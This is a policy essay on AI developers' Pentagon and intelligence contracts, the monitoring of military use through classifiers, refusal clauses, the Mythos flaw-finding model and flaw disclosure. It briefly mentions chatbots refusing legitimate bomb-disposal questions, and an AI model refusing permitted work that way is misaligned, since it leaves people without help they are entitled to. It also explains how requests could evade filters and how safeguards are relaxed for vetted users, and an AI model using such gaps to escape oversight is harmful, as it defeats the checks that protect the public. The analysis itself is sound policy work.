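Filters, or classifiers, are separate programs that read prompts and answers, then block them or flag them for review. They can catch a pattern across many requests, but whoever controls the computers can switch them off. A flag only helps if someone with a security clearance reads it and is free to act. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, writes that Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security customers, had classifiers as well as on-site engineers who could monitor queries. He relies partly on private sources and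 doesn't know whether the contract guaranteed this access. His account seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement in court that it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. They could both be true if a cleared engineer saw some requests at the customer's site but couldn't report them to the company.

OpenAI relies heavily on filters and staff to enforce its limits. It says it supplies the Pentagon only through the cloud and runs its own "safety stack" (the filters and other checks around a model), with cleared engineers and safety researchers involved. It claims this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. If so, it has much more control than a developer that hands over a copy of its model. But in its July 2026 national security principles, OpenAI accepts that its "visibility may appropriately be limited" in some highly sensitive settings. It doesn't say whether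 these include the Pentagon's classified work.

### What the contract records contain

The contracts should show how much OpenAI and its competitors can see. The Intercept, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages on the four awards of July 2025 and their later amendments. But many of the pages are heavily redacted.

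OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The agreements also let the Pentagon brief them on its missions and the threats it faces, show them its plans for adopting AI and give them data for testing models on military tasks. In return, the companies comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, take part in simulated crises and explain what future models may be able to do. Google is also supposed to brief the Pentagon, sometimes in classified sessions, on how adversaries use AI.

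Developers learn a good deal from these exchanges about what the Pentagon wants from AI, but not whether an officer has used a model for something forbidden. The exchanges also make the seller an adviser on what the customer should buy. In the contracts, the Pentagon even asks the companies to forecast the risks of their own upcoming models. Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer who criticised its 2024 policy change, calls this a conflict of interest. She says such forecasts have had little evidence to support them and tend to stress risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. The Pentagon can hardly avoid asking the people who built a model what might go wrong with it, but she is right that someone who isn't selling the model should check the answer.

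Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, thinks the records cast doubt on the companies' limits. She points out that Anthropic and OpenAI declared red lines on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts that mention "autonomous systems". That phrase isn't evidence that anyone crossed a limit, because it could cover a mapping drone or a supply truck as well as a weapon, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic never objected to partly autonomous weapons. But she has good evidence for her broader point that developers worked more closely with the Pentagon than the public knew.

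Officials redacted the parts of the contracts that matter most for enforcement. They withheld descriptions of the products added as the project grew, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. They also removed the entire "System Oversight" section from OpenAI's amendment of 27 February. The released papers on Google and xAI have no such section, but there may be one in those companies' classified-network agreements, which The Intercept was still waiting for in September.

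#### The clause on refusals

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an update to OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003, includes a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates", which officials left unredacted. A separate document, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

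OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny agreeing to the clause. Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesman, said the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the language and that the signed contract doesn't include it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing".

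The signatures of 6 February show that the parties agreed on a P00003, but not which text they signed. A government office can easily send out the wrong file, and a lawyer who trusted that office would repeat the mistake. But the correction came only after reporters had alerted OpenAI. The Pentagon could settle the question by releasing the signed text. Neither side disputes that the Pentagon asked for the clause.

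An army can have innocent reasons to want fewer refusals. For example, a bomb-disposal team has to ask many questions about explosives that ordinary chatbots turn down. But a clause asking for "minimal" refusals goes further, since a developer could best satisfy it by removing every refusal, including the ones that protect its own red lines.

### OpenAI's published wording

OpenAI has published more of its contract than its competitors have of theirs, but only in extracts, as The Intercept (2026) pointed out in March. Outsiders cannot check these extracts against the rest of the contract.

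The main clause of OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", the standard Anthropic rejected. The clause also bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The contract cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's internal policy on autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon can rewrite. OpenAI's stated red line, no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, is therefore broader than the limit in this clause.

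OpenAI says a change of policy wouldn't matter, because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examines whether a contract can fix the rules in this way. The published extracts give some reason to doubt that OpenAI's does. They date the weapons directive (25 January 2023) only in a sentence about testing. The sentence containing the ban has no date, and neither does the phrase "applicable law". A drafter who wanted to fix the rules as they stood at signing would normally say so, though the contract may contain such wording in a part OpenAI hasn't published.

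OpenAI's stronger protection against autonomous weapons is technical. It supplies the model only through the cloud, and it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need to carry the model on board. Cloud-only supply would rule out a drone that has to keep fighting after it loses its radio link, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a model in a data centre from choosing targets and sending them to connected weapons.

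#### Testing the limit on purchased location data

Surveillance with purchased data is a realistic test of how a developer's limits are worded. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought phone location data and that its analysts had searched the American portion without warrants five times in two and a half years. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that American law doesn't prohibit feeding such data to an AI model in bulk.

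Suppose a Pentagon office buys a year of location records for every phone in an American city. The records identify phones by advertising codes instead of names. An analyst asks OpenAI's model to pick out the phones that were near a protest and work out where each one is at night.

The office could probably do this under the contract language OpenAI published on 28 February, which prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", as consistent with the legal authorities it listed. An official could argue that data anyone can buy isn't private, that a search confined to one protest isn't unconstrained, and that the listed authorities permit the search. SiliconANGLE (2026) also notes that the reference to private information left the Pentagon free to use data from brokers.

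Critics noticed the gap immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went back to the Pentagon, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had agreed on new language but had not yet formally signed it. The revised text prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, expressly including through the use of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". On a natural reading, this forbids the analyst's request. This was a real concession, because Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, has said that bulk collection of public information was a sticking point with Anthropic.

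A determined lawyer could still find loopholes. The ban covers only intentional surveillance of Americans, so an office looking for foreign spies could analyse the whole city's phones and call any surveillance of Americans incidental. It could also claim that advertising codes don't identify anybody, though a phone's overnight location usually reveals its owner. A lawyer could also argue that the new language forbids only surveillance that is already illegal, because it begins "Consistent with applicable laws". This argument is the weakest, because mentioning purchased data would serve little purpose if the clause allowed every lawful use of it.

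Catching the analyst would be harder than showing that the search broke the contract. If the request left out the word "protest", OpenAI's filters would see only coordinates and times. An engineer with a security clearance could ask where the data came from, but secrecy rules might forbid the analyst to answer. OpenAI's best protection here may be the Pentagon's assurance that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, won't use the service without a new agreement. Those agencies are the offices most likely to run such a search.

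#### The principles of July 2026

OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) applies the company's July principles to all its national security and law enforcement work, including the Pentagon contract. The principles define mass domestic surveillance partly as "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring", so the analyst's search might be acceptable if a superior had authorised it and limited its purpose. The definition also covers retaliation against people for exercising their rights, which would rule out the search if the office meant to punish the protesters, but OpenAI is badly placed to discover that motive. The March clause is stricter in this example, and it presumably still applies, since a company's principles can't loosen a contract.

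On weapons, the principles permit more than OpenAI's February summary suggested. They do not require a person to approve every action if people have made informed decisions about the type of target, the area and the duration. They allow targeting with "heightened scrutiny". A commander could perhaps release drones that choose their own targets within a set area for an hour. OpenAI says the principles are consistent with its rule against directing autonomous weapons, but most readers would have thought that rule prohibited such a mission.

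OpenAI expects its decisions on particular uses to accumulate into a kind of "case law". It promises to share what it learns with its staff, as far as security permits, but makes no such promise to the public, so outsiders would struggle to hold it to those precedents.

The principles are more useful about who should oversee use. Under them, OpenAI should not deploy powerful systems where "no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee their use". For risky work, they assign this role to government oversight officials, who could use audit logs and classifiers. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) announced an initiative in August to help oversight bodies build skills and tools. Government oversight is probably the most realistic approach to classified work, because an inspector general or a congressional committee can see records that a supplier can't,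 but it also means OpenAI's limits would often depend on the government policing itself.

### The terms reported for Google and xAI

Google signed its classified deal in late April 2026, two months after OpenAI. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* notes that the first report, by The Information, relied on one person familiar with the matter. Even less is known about xAI's deal. A defence official confirmed it to Axios a few days before Anthropic's deadline (*Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, 2026).

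| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permitted uses** | "all lawful purposes" | "any lawful government purpose" | "all lawful use" |
| **Domestic surveillance** | No deliberate tracking of Americans, even with purchased data | Mass surveillance "should not" happen | No limit reported |
| **Autonomous weapons** | Banned where law or policy requires human control | "should not" happen without proper human control | No limit reported |
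| **Control of filters** | OpenAI says it keeps full discretion | Google adjusts them at the government's request | Not reported |
| **Basis** | Extracts OpenAI published | Press report from an unnamed source | Press report from a defence official |

eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes the reported language. The parties agree that the Pentagon "should not" use Google's system for mass surveillance at home, or for autonomous weapons, "without appropriate human oversight and control". Contracts usually say "shall not" when they mean to prohibit something. It is also unclear whether the words about human oversight apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If they do, the Pentagon could run a mass surveillance programme as long as someone supervised it. Google's text does mention target selection, which OpenAI's clause on weapons leaves out,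 but the agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions.

Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who later resigned over the deal, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). He seems right about the reported clause, though the rest of the contract could contain firmer restrictions.

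The terms on filters probably matter more than the choice between "should" and "shall". If a filter blocked the search for protesters' phones, the Pentagon would have to persuade OpenAI to change it, whereas Google has apparently already agreed to make such adjustments on request. Officials may want these changes only where a filter blocks harmless work. Google might be able to refuse an improper request, but its engineers would need to know what the request was for, and they may not know that on secret work.

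The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* assumes that the other companies in the Pentagon's May announcement accepted the same terms as OpenAI. The reports about Google make that doubtful. Any comparison also somewhat favours OpenAI because it chose which parts of its contract to publish.

### Microsoft's withdrawal from an Israeli unit

Microsoft has shown that a supplier can enforce a limit on a military customer after the sale. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. Earlier that year, Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military and said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology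 to harm people in Gaza, though it admitted that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

After the Guardian's report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. The investigators had examined Microsoft's own accounts, internal documents and messages, but not anything the ministry had stored, because Microsoft promises customers that their content is private. Microsoft's records supported parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get.

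Microsoft could measure how much its customer used the service, but it needed a leak to learn the purpose. The recordings may have been moved before Microsoft acted. The Guardian reported that the unit had transferred the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft had stopped providing the service, but it could not make the unit delete the recordings or stop listening to them.

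A developer would find it harder to enforce its limits against the Pentagon than Microsoft did against a foreign ministry. Microsoft ran the computers and could switch the services off itself. OpenAI says it can do this too, but Anthropic says it could not. An American developer would also be accusing its own government, which has already tried to cut one developer off from every military contractor. The developer would first have to learn of the breach, but anyone who told a reporter about a classified American programme would risk prison.

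## Models kept from the public and supplied to intelligence agencies

To break into a foreign computer, an intelligence agency usually wants a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so has had no time to fix. Representative Andy Ogles told a House hearing in June 2026 that finding one in a widely used program used to take skilled researchers months (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Frontier models now do it much faster. In April 2026 Anthropic judged one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for public release and gave it only to chosen organisations. These reportedly included the National Security Agency (NSA), a Pentagon agency that protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones.

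### How long a secret flaw stays useful

In *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model*, Uren (2026) calls finding and exploiting flaws a "core competency" of the NSA and of Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. He thinks they must have any tool that dramatically speeds up this work, including a version of Claude without its limits on hacking. He also wants them to have access to every American developer's models, because the best one may change from month to month.

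A software flaw starts to lose its value to attackers when the software's maker publishes a fix, but it still works against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Publishing a fix can even help attackers for a while, because they can study it to find the flaw. According to Google data reported in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), attackers exploited 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Most of the growth seems to have come from flaws that were already public. A secret flaw is more useful to an agency because it works even against a target that installs every fix immediately.

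A flaw can also lose its value if somebody else finds it. In November Anthropic cut the time it gives software makers to repair serious flaws before it publishes them, from 90 days to 30. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes Anthropic's explanation that a bug one model can find is "increasingly likely to be found by another". Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, plans to reach the same limit by January 2028.

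Suppose, for illustration, that an agency wants to have 60 software flaws it can exploit at any time. If each stays usable for a year, the agency needs five new ones a month, but if each lasts only two months, it needs 30. By shortening the time flaws stay usable, AI can make each one worth less to the agency while making the agency more dependent on the model that finds them. The agency will always want the newest model, preferably before software makers can use it to repair the same programs.

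This puts a developer in an awkward position, because software makers want every flaw fixed and the agency wants some left unfixed. If the developer supplies the model to both, the makers will fix flaws the agency could have used. If it supplies only the agency, the agency can use those flaws for longer, but everyone who runs the software stays exposed.

### Mythos Preview and the NSA

Anthropic supplied software makers first, at least officially. It called the restricted release Project Glasswing, and Fortune (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the partners that could use Mythos Preview for defensive work. About 40 other organisations that maintain critical software got access, bringing the total to about 50, though many reports give it as 40. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and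 web browser, and that such abilities would soon spread to people who might not use them safely. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws after it got access.

In April, Axios reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview even though the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic. One source said the agency was among the Glasswing members that Anthropic hadn't named. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA didn't respond. British officials said their signals intelligence agency had access through the UK's AI Security Institute.

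Axios found that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian networks, did not have the model at that point. Anthropic said it had briefed CISA on what Mythos could do, and the administration had spent a year shrinking the agency, so CISA may have been slow to ask. Still, an agency that does both offensive and defensive work apparently got the model before CISA, which does only defensive work.

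The best evidence of how the NSA used Mythos concerns defence. In June Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that the model broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. A US official later told an Economist journalist that Warner had misunderstood, and that the NSA's own testers had been using the model to check internal networks, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The official was unnamed, but was trying to play down the story and so had no reason to invent the NSA's use of Mythos.

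#### The report of offensive work

Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join Glasswing at the start of June. That would bring the total to about 200, in more than 15 countries, though some outlets put it at 150. Around the same time, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that Anthropic had embedded about six engineers in the agency. The engineers were helping staff use the model and adapt it to specialised tasks, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*.

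All of these claims come from unnamed people familiar with the arrangement, who didn't know whether the engineers had taken part in live operations. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* notes that the NSA declined to confirm or deny the report and that Anthropic did not comment. Other outlets disagree about how much the Financial Times claimed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* describes offensive use as already happening. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, says the NSA had begun to explore offensive use, after testing its own systems and then looking for flaws in Microsoft's. Curry's version is safer because the sources said only that Mythos would be useful for getting into Chinese or Iranian networks.

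Even if the report is fully accurate, hacking foreign networks would not in itself cross either of the limits Anthropic fought over, on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. But it fits poorly with a programme that Anthropic publicly presented as defensive. Mail.ru's *СМИ*, a Russian summary of the report, says a source close to the company defended the work by arguing that you build a good defence by building a good offence. The argument has some merit, since people who practise attacks learn what defenders overlook. It doesn't justify keeping a particular flaw secret, however, because American hospitals and banks run much of the same software as the agency's targets.

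Later in June the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company pulled back its newest models, including Mythos 5. Two unnamed people told Defense One that parts of the NSA then lost access to Mythos 5, though one thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. The government's export controls thus interrupted its own agency's access to models that Anthropic had been willing to supply while fighting the Pentagon in court.

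### OpenAI's programme for defenders

OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* describes GPT-5.4-Cyber as a version of GPT-5.4 adapted for cybersecurity and available only to vetted members of a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI demonstrated the model in Washington to about 50 federal cyber defence staff, some from national security agencies. According to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, the company also started briefing members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so that they could apply for access. A source told Axios that governments go through the same vetting as companies.

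OpenAI then took a bigger risk than Anthropic had. Uren (2026) explains in *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation* that OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.5, to every customer and relied on safeguards to stop it from revealing dangerous flaws. Security workers who ran into the safeguards could have them relaxed by proving their identity, and established defenders could get special versions with fewer restrictions. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued that a broader programme would reach organisations such as local water utilities, which would never be on a short list of partners.

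By autumn the programme had several levels. D3 Security, which sells security software, says one level gives vetted defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber safeguards, and another gives them a model for checking whether a flaw can be exploited. Google runs a similar programme called Fairwind.

These programmes vet the customer, but a trusted customer may use a software flaw to defend networks or to attack them. OpenAI can confirm that an applicant is Australia's signals intelligence agency, which defends Australian networks and also breaks into foreign ones. If the agency searches a common program for flaws, OpenAI would struggle to tell from the search alone whether the agency plans to report them or exploit them.

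### Reasons for restricting a release

Anthropic says it restricted Mythos because the model was dangerous. Officials have pointed to the company's limited computing capacity, and a company in its position could also gain publicity, higher prices or favour with the government. Anthropic could have acted for all of these reasons at once, but the evidence would differ depending on which was the main one.

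| Main reason | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| **Danger** | Anthropic widens access once its safeguards pass tests, even if it had spare computing capacity earlier |
| **Scarce computing capacity** | Access widens when new data centres open, whatever the safety tests show |
| **Publicity** | Anthropic's claims go well beyond what outside testers find |
| **Higher prices** | Chosen customers pay far more than the extra cost of running the model |
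| **Favour with governments** | Agencies get better terms than companies, and Anthropic asks for something in return |

The danger appears to be real. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises and was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it and couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems. But the institute found that GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, might be even better at cyber tasks. Uren adds that Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, found some of the same bugs using older models and models with published weights.

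Provos is an expert who built his own tools for the purpose, so we can't tell from his results what a beginner could do with those models. GPT-5.5 also had safeguards, and Anthropic spent two months improving its own safeguards before it considered a wider release. Danger explains a delay of months quite well, but it is a weaker reason for a long restriction once competitors sell similar models. Just Security points out that restriction only delays the danger. At least one group had already gained unauthorised access to Mythos through a vendor.

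The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, describes Mythos's ability as only slightly ahead of the trend. Earlier models scored around 80% on one cyber test, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos. Talk of a sudden leap therefore looks exaggerated, but steady progress can also make models dangerous. Anthropic clearly benefited from the attention, though that doesn't mean its warning was false.

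Computing capacity is harder to judge from outside. White House officials, including the AI adviser David Sacks, believed Anthropic had less of it than its competitors, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. They opposed its plan to add about 70 companies to the programme. Presumably they feared that more users would slow the service for government agencies, so their objection is better evidence of the government's interest in restriction than of Anthropic's. Anthropic evidently thought it could serve 70 more companies, though serving the whole public would have taken far more capacity.

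If Anthropic couldn't have served the public anyway, it lost little revenue through the restriction, which would then be a poor test of whether the company gives up revenue for safety. Its business didn't suffer much overall. Curry reports that Anthropic projected revenue of $10.9 billion for the second quarter of 2026, more than it made in all of 2025, while its most powerful model was closed to the public.

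Anthropic promised partners up to $100 million in free use, according to Quartz (2026), so higher prices don't explain the first months well. The free use could still have been an introductory offer, like the one-dollar deals for federal agencies. The prices partners paid after it ran out would be better evidence.

Seeking the administration's favour better explains why Anthropic placed engineers inside the NSA, if the Financial Times is right that it did, than why it restricted the release. The timing suggests that favour may have played some part in the release. Anthropic announced Glasswing about five weeks after the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, and its talks with the White House about Mythos followed within two weeks. But a company that mainly wanted to please the administration probably would not have proposed an expansion the White House opposed, or invited organisations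 from more than 15 countries.

Danger and limited capacity together probably explain most of the decision. Anthropic could make this easier to judge by publishing its capacity forecasts from April and the test results it used to decide when to widen access.

#### What the government gains from a delay

The government has its own reason to like restricted releases. The voluntary testing scheme that President Trump set up by executive order on 2 June gives agencies the most capable models 30 days before other customers. The White House presented the scheme mainly as a way to assess risks. A columnist in Semafor's *View* thinks its real use is to give the government a head start, which could help with both attack and defence. During those 30 days, agencies could search widely used software for flaws, using a model that most of the software's makers didn't yet have.

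At present, however, such a head start doesn't last long. Aspen Digital reports that a researcher has already used Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to find new flaws, although British and American government testers judged it well below the best cyber models. An agency can have the best model to itself for a while, but others can now use AI to find flaws too.

### Flaw brokers and NSO Group

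Governments were buying secret software flaws long before AI could find them. Brokers buy the flaws from researchers and resell them, mostly to governments. In 2019 Zerodium, an American broker, publicly offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without its owner doing anything. In 2023 Operation Zero, a Russian broker, offered up to $20 million for tools to break into phones and said it sold only to Russian customers. Software makers also pay researchers, but usually much less. Google's top reward for breaking into one of its Pixel phones is $1.5 million, according to Uren, and it has lowered other rewards because AI has made bugs easier to find.

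A broker makes money only while a flaw stays secret, so it has no reason to help anyone fix it. Researchers can try to sell only to brokers whose customers they trust, but they can't control who eventually uses the flaw. Employers can't always control their staff either. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former manager at the American defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty to stealing hacking tools made for the US and its allies and selling them to a Russian broker. An employee could steal and sell an AI model in the same way, even if its developer had never offered it to a rival state.

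The Israeli company NSO Group sold governments a finished product, the Pegasus spyware, which could take over a phone and read its messages. NSO said it sold only to vetted agencies fighting crime and terrorism, with the approval of Israel's defence ministry. In 2021 a group of newspapers and Amnesty International reported that customers had used Pegasus against journalists, activists and politicians. That November the US Commerce Department put NSO on a trade blacklist, which cut it off from much American technology. In 2025 a jury awarded about $168 million to WhatsApp, which had sued NSO for using its service to deliver the spyware. A judge later reduced the award to about $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again.

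The comparison with NSO is useful for thinking about customer vetting. NSO had a list of acceptable customers, a contract that limited use and a licence from its government, but agencies still used Pegasus against the people they wanted to watch. NSO also couldn't rely on friendly governments to protect it indefinitely. Washington blacklisted the company after the FBI had bought a licence to test Pegasus. Governments have since agreed on voluntary principles for spyware, but have no equivalent for AI models that find software flaws.

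The business incentives are very different, though. NSO sold almost entirely to states and had little business without them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their money elsewhere. NSO's product stopped working when Apple or WhatsApp repaired the flaws it used. Anthropic sells to companies like these and can profit by helping them make the repairs. A developer that exploited flaws instead of helping to repair them would be working against some of its best customers.

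In one way, a developer's model could do more harm than a software flaw sold by a broker, because the flaw loses its value once it is repaired, while the model can find another. According to CEPA, AI developers resemble neither defence contractors, which build what the government specifies under strict rules, nor ordinary technology companies, which sell products and manage their liability. If Anthropic's engineers really are adapting Mythos for the NSA, that part of the company's business has moved closer to a contractor's.

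### Who decides whether to disclose a flaw

American agencies don't have to report every flaw they find to the software's maker. They are supposed to decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies with different interests, or "equities", argue over whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying. According to *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026), the process exists partly because some flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to tell the makers about them. Michael Daniel oversaw the process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator.

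The White House published the current rules in 2017. An agency that learns of a new flaw that isn't publicly known submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs. The other agencies then say whether they have an interest, and their representatives meet as a review board. They weigh the flaw's value for intelligence or police work against how many people use the software, how likely someone else is to find the flaw and how much damage an attack could do. They also consider the effects on American companies and foreign relations. If they decide to disclose the flaw, the agency normally tells the maker within seven working days. Otherwise, they reconsider the decision each year. The rules make exceptions for some sensitive operations and for agreements with partners.

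Whether this process covers a flaw found by a developer's model depends on who learns of it. If NSA staff find a flaw with Mythos, the process should apply, because the rules don't depend on the tool used. The same is presumably true if an embedded engineer finds it while working on the agency's systems. But if Anthropic finds a flaw during its own tests and tells no agency, the process doesn't apply, and the company's disclosure policy determines what happens. China goes further, and has required makers of network products since 2021 to report flaws in them to a ministry within 48 hours.

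An agency could use a gap between these cases. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor to get into the iPhone of a dead gunman in San Bernardino, California. It didn't buy the technical details of the method, so it said it had no flaw to submit to the process. An agency could likewise pay a developer for access to a target's system and never ask which flaw the model had used. A model working automatically on the agency's own computers might also find and use a flaw without anyone recording it. The government could close this gap by requiring agencies to log every flaw a model uses on their behalf and submit it for review.

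The larger problem is the number of flaws AI can find. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that agencies disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023. By June 2026, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones with Mythos. A board that debates flaws individually could not deal with even a small fraction of that number. Healey and Daniel conclude that the process needs to change because AI is finding so many flaws.

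A general presumption in favour of disclosure would be the simplest change. AI strengthens the case for it, because if an American model can find a flaw, a Chinese one is likely to find it before long. An agency might reply that it should use a short-lived flaw quickly instead of disclosing it. But that would at least require a decision within days, and a yearly review makes little sense for a flaw that may stay secret for only a few weeks.

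The government has set up a separate system to get software flaws found by AI repaired. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse created under the June executive order, collects reports that companies submit voluntarily, checks them, removes duplicates and passes them to software makers. The experts in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) think the government has promised too much, but they expect the clearinghouse to help organisations decide which flaws to repair first.

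The Treasury, CISA and the War Department, which includes the NSA, run Gold Eagle together. A developer that reports a flaw there may therefore be telling colleagues of the people most eager to exploit it before it is fixed. A published rule that no agency may exploit a flaw reported to Gold Eagle would give companies a better reason to take part.

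## How revenue and competition enter the decision to release a model

Anthropic warned in its October 2026 IPO prospectus that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Any developer deciding whether to release a model has the same problem. Further testing may find a dangerous fault, but a competitor may release first. People disagree about whether dependence on sales makes a developer in this position more reckless or more careful.

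### What sales do to testing

The pessimistic account starts from how quickly models go out of date. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter. No paid service from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has led the market for long, and the research institute Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Three extra months of testing could use up much of the time in which a new model sells best. Anthropic wouldn't lose 80% of its sales if it stopped releasing models, though, since most customers would presumably keep using the old one for a while.

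Anthropic has signed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of this falls due within 12 months. That is slightly more than Anthropic would take in over a year at the rate of its third quarter, when its revenue was $16.96 billion. Many of these costs are fixed, while customers mostly pay by use, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

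Anthropic could afford a delay. At the end of September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, before it sold any shares to the public. Its revenue had grown by about $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If a three-month delay cost it another increase of that size, the loss would be about 4% of that amount. So lack of money probably wouldn't force Anthropic to release a model early, though fear of falling behind might. A developer with less cash would feel both pressures.

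On the optimistic account, revenue makes careful releases possible. Safety researchers need the most capable models to study and the computers to run them on, and a company without sales can't pay for either for long. Dario Amodei made a version of this argument when Anthropic's shares began trading in November. In a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he wrote that the company's improved finances strengthened its "resolve to do the right thing", and that staff would have to put more effort into double- and triple-checking its systems. The strength of this argument depends on what share of the money goes to safety, because revenue also pays for the computers that will train the next, more capable model.

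Customers may want safety too, but mainly the kinds that protect them. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Amodei told Fortune in 2025 that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. A bank, for example, will stop paying for a model that invents figures or deletes its files. But the bank loses nothing when a stranger uses the same model to write malware, so it has little reason to pay more for a model that refuses such requests.

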